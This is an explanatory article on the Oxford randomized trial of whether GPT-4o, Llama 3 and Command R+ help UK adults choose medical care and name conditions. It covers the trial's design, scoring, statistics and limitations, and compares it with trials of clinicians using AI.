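# The Oxford trial of chatbots for public medical decisions

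## Medical knowledge, medical decisions and the difference between them

The Oxford trial was a randomized experiment on whether AI chatbots help members of the public decide what to do about a medical problem. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom read short accounts of an illness and said what they would do about it. Some used a chatbot, and the rest used whatever source they would normally use at home. Bean, Payne and colleagues reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026) that the people with a chatbot chose no better than the people without one, although the same AI models could usually name a relevant condition when the researchers gave them the case directly.

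A chatbot here is a large language model (LLM) that a person talks with. An LLM is an AI system that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it.

Even if a system can identify an illness, whether it helps the person who has it depends on the information they exchange.

### One headache, two questions

In a case that Bean and colleagues wrote for the trial, a 20-year-old engineering student is at the cinema with friends on a Friday night when he suddenly gets a very severe headache. He has no long-term illness and no family history of one. He has to work out what might be causing the headache and where, if anywhere, to go for care.

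To work out what a patient might have, doctors make a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. The student's list includes subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding into the space around the brain), meningitis (inflammation of the membranes that cover the brain) and cluster headache, which is extremely painful but not fatal. The list is provisional, and an unlikely condition can deserve attention before a likely one if it is dangerous enough. Doctors call the dangerous ones "red flag" conditions.

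A disposition is the level of care a person decides to seek, which answers the question of where to go. Bean and colleagues offered five, modeled on the ways into the UK's National Health Service (NHS). Self-care is for problems people can manage without expert help. A routine appointment with a general practitioner is for problems that need expert advice but can wait. Urgent primary care is for people who should see a professional quickly, but not in a hospital. Accident and emergency (A&E) is for conditions that need hospital treatment, and an ambulance is for conditions that need treatment to start on the way to the hospital. The student needs emergency care.

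Triage means sorting cases by how urgently they need care. Nurses do it at the hospital entrance, and people who do it at home for their own symptoms are self-triaging. If the student takes a painkiller and goes to bed, he under-triages, meaning he chooses less urgent care than his case needs. Someone who calls an ambulance for a common cold over-triages. Bean and colleagues reported the two errors separately because they do different kinds of damage. Under-triage can kill the patient. One case of over-triage does little harm, but a great many would fill emergency departments with people who don't need to be there. Avoiding under-triage is therefore not enough, since a chatbot that sent everybody to A&E would never miss an emergency but would be useless. Even so, a developer that fears blame for missed emergencies has some incentive to make its chatbot over-triage.

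The student could get one of his questions right and the other wrong. He might make a good decision by going straight to A&E without ever having heard of a subarachnoid hemorrhage. Conversely, in the sample answer Bean and colleagues use to illustrate their design, a participant suspects meningitis, which is on the doctors' list, and so chooses urgent primary care, which is not urgent enough.

The student comes from a vignette, a written description of an invented patient that researchers use in place of a real case. Vignettes put nobody at risk, give every participant the same problem, and let doctors agree on the right answer beforehand. They are also somewhat less realistic, because a person reading about a headache is neither in pain nor frightened, and somebody else has already put the symptoms into words.

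### What a medical exam measures

Most of the early evidence that LLMs know medicine came from benchmarks, which score models on fixed sets of questions with known answers. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced MedQA, the most widely used medical benchmark, in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* They assembled it from real and mock licensing exams for doctors in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, each with four possible answers. Some ask for a single fact, while others describe a patient and ask for the most probable diagnosis, the next examination or the best treatment.

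One of the questions concerns a 27-year-old man who comes to urgent care with pain on urination. The text supplies his temperature, blood pressure and pulse, the findings of a physical examination, and the results of a urine test, a look at the sample under the microscope and a culture. It also mentions that he had unprotected sex on a recent trip, a fact that he "admits" when someone asks him about travel. The candidate then chooses between chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. (The answer is chlamydia.)

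In 2020, the best system Jin and colleagues tried got 36.7% of the US questions right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The usual pass mark is around 60%, and LLMs now score close to perfectly on licensing exams. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an older suite of medical recall questions as mostly saturated, meaning that the best models do so well that their scores no longer show which is better.

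A system could not get nearly all of the questions right without a great deal of medical knowledge and the ability to combine it, because many of them require a chain of inferences, from symptoms to a disease and from the disease to its cause or treatment. Such a score does not show whether a person who consults the system will make better decisions.

By the time an exam question begins, a clinician has already examined the man with painful urination, ordered the tests, thought to ask about travel and written it all down in a paragraph. The student in the cinema has no test results, and he may not realize that the suddenness of his headache is the most important thing about it. If he types that his head hurts and asks what to do, the model has to work from that or ask him for more. Doctors interview patients because patients often do not know which of their symptoms matter.

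Exam questions also leave out what happens after the model answers. In a consultation, the person receiving the answer may misread it, disbelieve it or pick the wrong item from several suggestions. The exam tests decisions a doctor makes about a patient who has already come in, whereas the student has to decide whether to go in at all.

Harder exams do not close these gaps. In the Medmarks tests, 61 models of all sizes averaged only about 24% on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, so there is still room to measure more knowledge. But harder questions are still written out in full by someone else. Warner and colleagues themselves complain that established benchmarks rarely resemble real uses such as an open-ended conversation between a patient and a physician.

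### Standalone and assisted accuracy

Standalone accuracy is how often a model is right when researchers give it the whole case directly, while assisted accuracy is how often a person is right after using the model. Neither alone shows whether the model helped, because that also depends on how often similar people are right without it.

*S* is the model's standalone accuracy, *A* is the accuracy of people assisted by the model, and *C* is the accuracy of a control group without it. The model's benefit to its users is *A* − *C*, and *S* − *A* is how far they fall short of the model they consulted. A high *S* does not guarantee any minimum value of *A* − *C*, so a model can be nearly always right on its own and still not help its users.

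In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult vignettes to 97 kidney specialists and other doctors, and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the three they named. Doctors without AI scored 37.2%, those who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. The suggestions therefore raised doctors' accuracy by about 20 percentage points, but they still scored about 20 points lower than the model alone.

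Bentegeac and colleagues could also see where the shortfall arose, because the clinicians in the AI group answered both before and after seeing GPT-5's suggestion. In 178 instances, the clinician's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. The clinicians corrected 85 of those answers and left the other 93 wrong.

However, *A* need not lie between *C* and *S*. If people catch a model's mistakes, the pair may do better than either one alone. This happened in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial in which 68 students worked on cases of joint and autoimmune disease. Students with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, put the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for students with traditional resources. They also did better than GPT-4o by itself.

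### Clinicians with AI before the Oxford trial

When Bean and colleagues planned their experiment, the best-known results suggested that access to an accurate AI might not improve people's decisions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was an image classifier, not an LLM, and it estimated the probability that a disease was present. In the August 2026 version of the paper, which covers 227 radiologists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average.

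The radiologists' estimates moved toward the AI's, but according to Agarwal and colleagues they made two mistakes in combining its predictions with their own judgment. They gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated them as independent of their own reading when they were not. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow on the lung and the AI gives a higher probability of pneumonia because of the same shadow. A radiologist who treats that figure as an independent second opinion counts the shadow twice. Too little weight would, by itself, only have reduced the benefit, but double counting can make assistance harmful. In the data, the AI's predictions helped when they were confident and hurt when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, hospitals would do best to give most cases to either a radiologist or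 the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with the AI's help.

The pattern looked similar with LLMs. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All of them could use their normal reference works and search engines, and half also had GPT-4. The score covered the quality of the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The median was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. One explanation Goh and colleagues offer is that they had refined their instructions to the model over several rounds, while the physicians typed whatever came to mind. If that is right, the 92% partly reflects the researchers' skill in writing instructions.

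Goh and colleagues ran their sessions in November and December 2023, with a model several generations behind the current ones. Later trials have mostly found that clinicians do diagnose vignettes better with an LLM, though usually less well than the LLM alone. Training may explain some of the difference. In Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues first gave 58 physicians 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognize its errors. LUMS, the researchers' university in Lahore, reports that the physicians scored an average of 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional online resources. The AI alone scored higher still, but the physicians did better in 31% of cases, apparently because the AI had missed red flags or facts about the patient's circumstances.

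Better recorded decisions also may not make patients healthier. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits to clinics in Kenya, where clinicians with an LLM tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial of 9,691 patients in the same network. Clinicians with the tool again recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the others, with no significant difference after statistical adjustment. Treatment failed so rarely in both groups that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

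### The chatbot as a front door

In all of these studies, a person with medical training stood between the AI and the patient. Health services were interested in going further and letting patients consult the AI first. This is usually called a "front door" to care, a phrase Bean and colleagues trace to NHS England and the UK government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, both in documents from 2025. A front door is wherever a patient first contacts the health system, such as a general practice or an emergency department. A chatbot in that position would take the patient's symptoms and help with self-triage, which means deciding whether to stay at home, book an appointment or go to hospital.

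A chatbot is available at night and on weekends, when professional advice often is not. It could extend medical expertise to people who have trouble getting any, and it could relieve overburdened services by keeping mild cases at home. It is also easier to deploy than a tool that has to fit into a hospital's routines. One in six American adults were already asking chatbots about health at least once a month. Medical experts disagreed about this use of chatbots. Some saw value in support outside the clinic, while others asked who would oversee the advice and who would be liable for it.

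The trials with clinicians could not settle whether chatbots would help the public make medical decisions, and their results support arguments either way. Members of the public know less medicine than doctors, so they have more to gain from a knowledgeable source. The medical students gained far more from GPT-4o than the kidney specialists and their colleagues did from GPT-5, though on different cases. But clinicians know which symptoms to report and can often tell a good suggestion from a bad one, advantages that patients lack, and even clinicians left about half of their correctable errors in place. A mistake made before a patient sees a doctor is also harder to correct than one made in the clinic, because someone whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured may never see the doctor who would have noticed it.

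## How the Oxford trial was set up

To test whether a chatbot helps people make medical decisions, Bean and colleagues wrote ten problems that members of the public could follow and doctors could mark. They gave each participant one or two.

### The scenarios and the answer key

Three doctors on the research team, Rebecca Payne, Guy Parsons and Aruna Ekanayaka, created the scenarios. The first drafts drew on the Clinical Knowledge Summaries of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance for the NHS. The team chose common conditions with symptoms that people can describe without medical vocabulary:

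- subarachnoid hemorrhage, which is what the student in the cinema has
- pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs
- pneumonia
- renal colic, the severe pain that a kidney stone usually causes
- gallstones
- ulcerative colitis, a long-term inflammation of the large bowel
- anemia, a shortage of healthy red blood cells
- tinnitus, a ringing or other noise in the ears
- allergic rhinitis, of which hay fever is one form
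- the common cold

Each scenario had five possible dispositions: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, A&E and an ambulance. The three doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed that one of the five was unambiguously the best to a trained professional. That one became the gold-standard disposition.

Four other doctors then read the finished scenarios without knowing the intended answers. Each listed a differential diagnosis and any red flag conditions. In every case their lists included the condition the team had based the scenario on, which suggests the texts were clear. Bean and colleagues combined the lists into the gold standard for conditions, so a condition counted as relevant even if only one of the four had listed it. The seven doctors were five general practitioners and two intensive care specialists, with an average of 24 years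 in practice.

The answer key is better supported for conditions than for dispositions, because the conditions came from doctors who had no part in writing the scenarios. The dispositions came from the same three doctors who wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed. Another experienced doctor might have sent one of these patients to urgent primary care where the three chose a routine appointment. Such an error would affect people with and without a chatbot alike, so it could make everyone look worse at choosing care than they are, but it would not obviously favor one group.

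Every scenario has three parts. The first gives the symptoms in a short history, the second describes the patient's lifestyle, and the third covers long-term illnesses, smoking, drinking and diet. All of them include more detail than a reader needs, because real patients also have to work out which facts matter. The scenarios were new, so they could not have been in the models' training data, and the models had to apply what they had learned to unfamiliar cases.

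Bean and colleagues ran three small pilot studies before the main trial. As a result, they reworded the instructions and rewrote the scenarios to describe "you" instead of a patient.

### Recruitment and the four groups

The participants came from Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid online research. They had to live in the UK, speak English and be over 18. Bean and colleagues collected the data between 21 August and 14 October 2024 and paid each person £2.25. Before the scenarios, participants answered a survey about their education, English, internet habits, medical expertise and experience with LLMs. Prolific also helped fund the work. Bean and colleagues state that the funders had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish.

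The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots or to the control group, and used stratified sampling to make each group resemble the adult population of the UK. Each person judged at most two of the ten scenarios. The researchers collected data until each group had supplied 600 responses, for a total of 2,400.

| Group | People | Responses | People who gave only one response | People who left partway |
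|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 340 | 600 | 80 | 26 |
| Llama 3 | 343 | 600 | 86 | 30 |
| Command R+ | 314 | 600 | 28 | 25 |
| Control | 301 | 600 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 1,298 | 2,400 | 196 | 101 |

(The number of people who gave one response follows from the two columns before it, since nobody gave more than two. The people who left partway are not among the 1,298.)

If about half of the answers are right, a trial with 600 responses in each group has roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of 8 percentage points between two groups. It could easily have missed a chatbot that improved people's decisions by 3 or 4 points. The statistical tests also treat all 600 responses as independent, although most people gave two. If people who do well on one scenario tend to do well on the next, the true margins of error are a little wider than the published ones.

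Each group gave only about 60 responses per scenario, so percentages for a single scenario have a margin of error of up to 13 points. More participants would have narrowed that margin, but the trial would still have covered only ten medical problems.

The three models represented different ways the public might encounter an LLM. Bean and colleagues picked OpenAI's GPT-4o because it had the largest user base. Meta's Llama 3 has open weights, so anyone can download and adapt it, and a company building a specialized medical chatbot might well start from it. Cohere's Command R+ uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches the internet and draws on what it finds to write its answer. This might make it more reliable. Newer models have since replaced all three.

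Participants chatted through Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models with people, supported by the industry consortium MLCommons. They did not know which model they were using, and nothing in the interface indicated it. They had to send at least one message per scenario and could send as many more as they liked.

Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the NHS site. According to comments they left afterward, those who started with a search engine often ended up there too. In the autumn of 2024, Google and its competitors did not yet show AI-written summaries above most search results, so searches still mostly led to pages written by people.

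### From the headache to a score

The student's scenario begins, "You are playing the part of a 20-year-old male patient". It describes his headache, including the pain he feels when he looks down. It also says that he drinks regularly, shares an apartment with six friends, and has just finished some stressful exams. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* calls some of these details red herrings. A reader could easily blame the headache on the exams or the drinking.

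Two questions stayed visible throughout. Participants answered the first, "What healthcare service do you need?", by choosing one of the five dispositions, each with a short explanation beside it. The second asked them to explain their choice in free text and name all the medical conditions that seemed relevant, with "suspected broken bone" as an example of how specific to be. Participants also marked their confidence on a sliding scale.

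Each participant in a chatbot group then writes a message about the scenario, choosing how much of it to include and how to word it. One participant reported a sudden headache, the worst ever, with a stiff neck and trouble with light, and asked what to do. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) reprints conversations from other scenarios. One opens with only "I have a pain in my tummy". Another opens with a plea for urgent medical help, but the person then explains that it isn't an emergency.

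The disposition counts as correct only if it exactly matches the doctors' choice. For the student, the right answer is to go to the emergency department immediately, VentureBeat reports. A participant who chooses urgent primary care is marked wrong, just like one who chooses self-care, though choosing self-care is much more dangerous. To account for the size of an error, Bean and colleagues also compared how urgent the groups' choices were on the full five-point scale.

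Participants got credit for the conditions they listed if at least one was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalized. Someone who wrote "hangover, exam stress, meningitis" got the same credit as someone who wrote only "subarachnoid hemorrhage", because meningitis was on the list. Bean and colleagues adopted this rule because they had asked for *all* relevant conditions and penalizing wrong guesses would have punished people for complying. The rule could have rewarded people for listing every illness they could think of, but few can have done so, since the average answer named only 1.33 conditions.

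A computer program compared the participants' words with the list and accepted a match if no more than 20% of the characters differed. "Menengitis" passes, since one letter in ten is wrong, and so does the British spelling "haemorrhage". To choose the 20% limit, the researchers scored 200 answers by hand and looked for the setting that accepted the most correct answers without accepting wrong ones. At 20%, the program wrongly accepted two answers and wrongly rejected two. These errors cancel out, so they would hardly change a group's overall score. A spelling limit alone could not match a plain phrase such as "bleed on the brain" to the medical term for much the same thing, because the two share few letters.

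### Changes to the plan

Bean and colleagues preregistered the trial, posting its design and analysis plan on a public registry in advance. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to try many analyses and report only the one with a striking result, and it lets others see where the researchers departed from the plan.

The largest departure followed a technical failure. The researchers' platform reached the models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. During data collection the models began taking too long to reply, and the fault spread through the platform to the GPT-4o and Llama 3 groups. Bean and colleagues replaced 98 participants whose chatbot had not answered, but still paid them. They replaced another 13 because an error in Prolific's software had put them in more than one group.

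The researchers originally planned to have 300 people in each group and collect two responses from each person. After the failure, they decided to stop at 600 responses per group, with a maximum of two per person. This is why the GPT-4o group has 40 more people than planned and the Llama 3 group 43 more, while the control group is almost exactly the planned size. Changing a stopping rule can be a warning sign, because researchers who watch the results come in can stop when the results suit them. Here the planned number of responses stayed the same, so the researchers had little opportunity to do that.

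Replacing the 98 people was also reasonable, because a chatbot's advice cannot be tested if it never answers. Some faults remained in the data. In the conversation that begins with tummy pain, the participant agrees to try smaller meals, and the chatbot's next reply is blank. The participant asks another question and gets an answer. When Amelung and colleagues had two experts rate the chatbots' manner, one interpreted a missing reply as a technical problem and the other as hostility, and participants had no way of knowing which it was either.

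Bean and colleagues planned from the start to compare people with a chatbot to people without one. After preregistering the trial, they added tests of the models on their own to understand what had happened with the human participants. The contrast between what the models could do alone and what people achieved with them is therefore an explanation they looked for afterwards, which matters for how to read the results. That does not make the contrast wrong, and the tests are simple enough for others to repeat.

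Dropouts could also have distorted the comparison. If people who found their chatbot frustrating had given up, the more patient or skillful users would have remained, and the chatbots would have looked better than they were. Of the 493 people who started but did not finish, 392 never got past the opening survey, so they had not yet used a chatbot or looked anything up. The other 101 were spread fairly evenly across the groups, from 20 in the control group to 30 in the Llama 3 group, or between 6% and 8% of those who got past the survey. Differences of this size arise easily by chance (*P* = 0.814).

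### Acting ill for £2.25

Nobody in the trial was ill. Ethan Goh, whose own trial gave GPT-4 to physicians, objects in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that people may talk to a chatbot differently about an invented case than about their own health. The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* also points out that the participants were following a script.

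Bean and colleagues chose vignettes for the usual reasons, safety and like-for-like comparison, and they accept that their design leaves out the urgency and stress of a real emergency. They propose testing chatbots on scenarios first and moving toward more realistic conditions once the chatbots succeed. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, also defends the trial as a step toward realism, since earlier tests relied on tidy exam questions and real medicine is "messy". In the press release *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) compare such testing to the clinical trials that new medicines must pass. The comparison is only partly apt, because people in clinical trials of medicines usually have the disease being treated.

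It is unclear whether role-play makes the task easier or harder overall. It is easier in some ways, because a participant could copy the whole scenario into the chat, which no patient can do, and would probably type more carefully than someone with a blinding headache. It is harder in others, because the scenario may not include details that a patient would know, such as whether the pain spreads to the shoulder. Patients also have a stronger reason to keep asking until they understand.

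The control group role-played too, so role-play would bias the comparison only if it affected the two groups differently. It might, because a chatbot depends on what its user tells it and may ask for more, whereas a web page lists symptoms whether or not the reader has mentioned them. If pretending makes people describe their symptoms in less detail, it would harm the chatbot users more.

The low pay raises a similar problem. Participants received £2.25 for two surveys and the scenarios, however carefully they answered. Someone who wants to finish quickly will send one short message and accept the first reply, and so might do worse with a chatbot than a worried patient would. But a hurried person in the control group will also skim one page or guess, and copying a chatbot's first suggestion could well beat guessing. Paying all groups equally keeps the comparison fair in one sense, but the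 trial cannot show how much more a motivated person would get out of a long conversation. It is better evidence about quick, casual use than about persistent questioning by a worried person.

People in the chatbot groups also could not choose their tool, while everyone in the control group could use a familiar method. Some chatbot users had presumably never asked an LLM about their health and would not have done so by themselves, and people who choose to consult a chatbot may be better at it. Bean and colleagues answer that their results show the effect of *instructing* people to use an LLM, and they analyzed everyone in their assigned group, whatever they did. This is close to what a health service needs to know if it wants to make a chatbot the first point of contact, because its patients would not have chosen the chatbot either. The results are less informative about people who already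 use chatbots every day.

Some participants did not follow the instructions. Afterward, everyone rated how much they had relied on each source of information. A random response from the GPT-4o group has about a 76% chance of showing more reliance on an LLM than a random response from the control group, counting ties as half. This figure would be 50% if the groups did not differ and 100% if they did not overlap. The groups therefore behaved differently, as Bean and colleagues argue, but with some overlap, which tends to make any real difference between groups look smaller.

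The chatbots also differed somewhat from those people use at home. The Decoder objects that participants reached the models through the API rather than an app such as ChatGPT, and that the models had no system instructions, which a company gives its chatbot before the user types anything. A company could use these to make its chatbot ask about symptoms before suggesting a cause. Because all three models shared one plain interface, participants could not tell them apart or be swayed by a brand's reputation. However, this meant that the trial tested the underlying models rather than the products built on them.

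The choice of control group may matter most. Bean and colleagues based their scenarios on NICE guidance, modeled the five answers on the ways into the NHS, and compared the chatbots with people who often consulted the NHS website. That site explains common conditions in plain language and tells readers when to see a general practitioner and when to go to A&E. A participant who found the right page therefore had something close to the correct answer, from the same health system that had shaped the question. The models had learned from text from around the world and had to fit their advice to British services.

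Bean and colleagues chose everyday problems because people look these up when no professional is at hand. They let the control group do what it would normally do because that is what a chatbot would replace. A comparison with people who had no help would have overstated the chatbots' benefit. Still, the control group had unusually good help for these problems. The researchers note that results might differ for rare diseases, or for common ones with unusual symptoms, where the right page is harder to find. Results might also differ in countries where searching for symptoms is less likely to lead to a free, reliable public website.

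## What the trial measured in people and in the models alone

Participants with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group did, and they named a relevant condition less often. Across all four groups, only 43.0% of responses gave the right level of care, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five options. The models did better on their own, when Bean and colleagues gave them the full scenarios and asked them the same questions 60 times per scenario.

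| Group | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition, people | Right disposition, model alone | Right disposition, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | under 34.5% | 64.7% | under 44.2% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | under 34.5% | 48.8% | under 44.2% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | under 34.5% | 55.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control | n/a | 47% | n/a | about 43% |

(The limits of 34.5% and 44.2% apply to all three chatbot groups. The control group's 47% comes from The Decoder. Its 43% follows from the overall average, because no chatbot group differed from it by as much as 2 percentage points.)

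### Naming a condition and choosing care

The groups differed most clearly in the conditions people named. For each of the three chatbots, a gap from the control group as large as the one in the trial would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials if the chatbot made no difference. Bean and colleagues also counted the relevant conditions in each answer. The 95% confidence interval for the average was 0.55 to 0.67 in the control group, 0.42 to 0.54 with GPT-4o, 0.39 to 0.50 with Llama 3, and 0.34 to 0.43 with Command R+. Command R+ users named the fewest relevant conditions on average, even though it was the model that searched the internet before answering.

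Bean and colleagues found that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of all chatbot users combined (95% confidence interval for this odds ratio, 1.45 to 2.13). The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The control group succeeded 47% of the time, so its odds were 47 to 53, or about 0.89. Dividing 0.89 by 1.76 gives the chatbot users odds of about 0.50, or one success for every two failures, which is a success rate of about 34%.

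The control group was about 40% more likely to identify the right conditions (47% compared with 34%), a large gap of about 13 percentage points. VentureBeat seems to have misread the ratio when it reported that the control group was 76% more likely to do so. The control group was also more likely to name a red flag condition, by a ratio of 1.57 (95% confidence interval, 1.28 to 1.92).

Bean and colleagues found no significant difference in the choice of care between the control group and the users of GPT-4o (*P* = 0.683), Llama 3 (*P* = 0.560) or Command R+ (*P* = 0.861). A *P* value of 0.683 means that two equally good groups would differ by at least this much in about two trials out of three. The test statistics correspond to differences of about 0.5 to just under 2 points.

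In their discussion, Bean and colleagues write that chatbot users were no better than the control group at judging urgency and worse at identifying conditions. Their abstract describes both results as "no better than the control group", as does Nature Asia's press summary. This is true, but it understates the result for conditions. Merging the two results could lead a reader to conclude that the chatbots had no effect on anything, or that they led people to worse decisions about care, and the trial supports neither conclusion.

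People who used a chatbot knew less about what was wrong but chose care equally well. One possible reason is that an internet search tends to end on a page headed with the name of an illness, while a chatbot can tell someone to rest or see a doctor without naming one.

Alternatively, people may have chosen what care to seek mainly from the scenario itself. Many participants already knew roughly what general practitioners and emergency departments are for, and some of the control group relied on what they knew. If most people in every group decided this way, the source of information would hardly have mattered. We cannot tell from the trial whether they did, because participants did not answer before looking anything up. Bentegeac and colleagues could see which answers their kidney specialists changed after reading GPT-5's suggestion, whereas Bean and colleagues have only the final choice.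 Their 43% could therefore reflect a great deal of help from both chatbots and websites, or very little from either.

### How large a benefit the trial could have missed

A result that is not significant leaves room for a real effect. How much room depends on the number of responses and on how much they vary. With 600 responses in each group and about 43% of them right, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups is

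1.96 × √(2 × 0.43 × 0.57 / 600) ≈ 0.056,

or 5.6 percentage points. The product 0.43 × 0.57 is the variance of a single answer that is either right or wrong. The 2 is there because chance affects both groups, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of an estimate that covers 95% of the cases.

If 264 of 600 responses were right with a chatbot (44%) and 258 of 600 without one (43%), the estimated benefit would be 1 point, with a confidence interval from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 6.6. That would rule out a benefit of 10 points, but not a benefit of 5 or a harm of 4. Either effect would be small for one person, but if a million people consulted a chatbot about where to go for care, a 5-point benefit would mean 50,000 more of them choosing the right place.

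Whether a margin of this size matters also depends on how much participants could have gained. If they had always adopted the model's choice of care, they would have been as accurate as the model alone. With GPT-4o, that would have put them about 22 points above the control group. The trial rules out a benefit of more than about 7 points for GPT-4o, so its users got at most a third of the available gain. With Command R+, the available gain was 12 or 13 points, and its users got at most about half of it.

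The null result is much less informative for Llama 3. Its standalone accuracy on disposition was 48.8%, only about 6 points above the control group, so the trial could easily have missed the gain even if people had followed its advice perfectly. Bean and colleagues also found no significant difference in disposition accuracy between Llama 3 alone and people using it (*P* = 0.118). It is therefore hard to tell whether users failed to benefit from Llama 3's advice on where to go or whether following it would have helped them little.

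These margins are calculated as if the 600 responses in a group were independent, although most people gave two. In the extreme case, where each person's two answers were either both right or both wrong, the second would add no information, and the margin of 5.6 points would grow to nearly 8.

The true margin is probably much closer to 5.6 points, because a person's two scenarios could be as different as a cold and a blood clot in the lungs. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between a person's two answers, the margin would be about 6.1 points. Bean and colleagues have published the data, so anyone can calculate the margin properly by grouping the answers by person. The shortfall in naming conditions holds even in the extreme case, where the gap of about 13 points between the control group and all chatbot users would have a margin of between 6 and 7.

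Bean and colleagues chose the sample size to get enough people from each part of the UK population. A trial designed to find a benefit of 3 points would have needed several times as many people. Combining the three chatbot groups gives 1,800 responses to compare with the control group's 600, which reduces the margin slightly, to about 4.6 points. But it also averages over three quite different models, and could hide that one helped and another did harm.

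### Underestimating urgency

People in all four groups tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors did (*P* < 0.001 in each). Underestimating urgency is more dangerous than overestimating it, and the chatbots did not correct this tendency.

The tendency to underestimate urgency may come partly from the mix of scenarios. An ambulance is the most urgent option, so any wrong answer to a case that needs one is an underestimate. The reverse is true of cases that need only self-care. If a set had many urgent cases, even random guesses would underestimate urgency more often than they overestimated it. This does not affect the comparison between groups, because participants in every group drew their scenarios at random from the same ten.

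There are faint signs that two of the chatbots made people more cautious. A random response from the GPT-4o group had a 53.6% chance of being for more urgent care than one from the control group, again counting ties as half. The figures were 52.9% for Llama 3 and 51.4% for Command R+. For GPT-4o the *P* value was 0.023, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. However, making three such comparisons increases the chance of a fluke, and a common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving about 0.017 here. GPT-4o's result does not meet that threshold, so Bean and colleagues report no significant effect.

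The effect, if real, is small, but it might do some good because these participants were not cautious enough to begin with. Someone who chooses urgent primary care instead of self-care when the case needs A&E is still wrong under the scoring rule, but is more likely to see a professional in time. The result is also somewhat reassuring for health services that expect chatbots to send them many healthy people, though Bean and colleagues think the services should keep watching for this as chatbot use grows.

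The control group named red flag conditions more often than the chatbot users but showed no sign of choosing more urgent care. Evidently, people can recognize that an illness could be dangerous without acting on it.

Results also varied widely between scenarios. For several combinations of model and scenario, fewer than 20% of participants got one of the two questions right. That is well below the average on either question, even allowing for the wide margin of error on a single scenario. An overall score of 43% can include easy cases that most people judge correctly and hard ones that almost everyone gets wrong, and the risk to patients depends heavily on whether the hard cases are minor illnesses or emergencies.

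### Whether the models had an easier test

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, about 60 percentage points more often than the people who used them. They chose the right disposition in 56.3% of cases, about 12 points above the upper limit for the chatbot groups. The gap is so much larger for conditions partly because of how Bean and colleagues scored the answers.

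Because one match was enough and wrong guesses were not penalized, the scoring favored longer lists of conditions. People named 1.33 conditions on average, so most of them can only have named one. Bean and colleagues do not give this average for the models in the article, but an LLM asked for "all specific medical conditions" will often list several.

The length of the list can matter enormously. Of the conditions that participants named, 38.7% were relevant. If a person made six guesses of that quality, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one would be relevant is

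1 − (1 − 0.387)⁶ ≈ 0.95,

which is almost exactly the models' average score. A single guess would succeed 38.7% of the time. Real guesses are not independent, because someone who has misunderstood a case will tend to be wrong repeatedly, so six real guesses would do worse than this. It also takes medical knowledge to think of six plausible illnesses, which most people lack. The calculation does not show that the models were guessing. It does show that a person and a model could be equally good at judging which condition is likely and still end up more than 50 points apart.

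A score of 94.9% therefore means that 94.9% of the answers mentioned at least one condition on the doctors' list, not that the model gave the right diagnosis that often. The comparison would have been fairer if every answer had been limited to the same number of conditions. Bentegeac and colleagues did this by allowing three diagnoses per case. The program that matched answers to the list probably also helped the models a little, since an LLM is more likely than a person to write the standard medical term.

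The same doubt applies, more weakly, to the comparison between chatbot users and the control group. If the control group, who read websites, wrote longer lists, that would explain some of their lead. But both groups answered the same question in the same box, so there is less reason to expect a large difference in length between them than between a person and an LLM.

When tested alone, the models also received the whole scenario, with every symptom the doctors had thought worth including. Participants had read the same text, but the chatbot they used received only what they typed. They could have roughly matched the models' standalone score by pasting in the full scenario with the question, which a patient, who has no written scenario, could not do.

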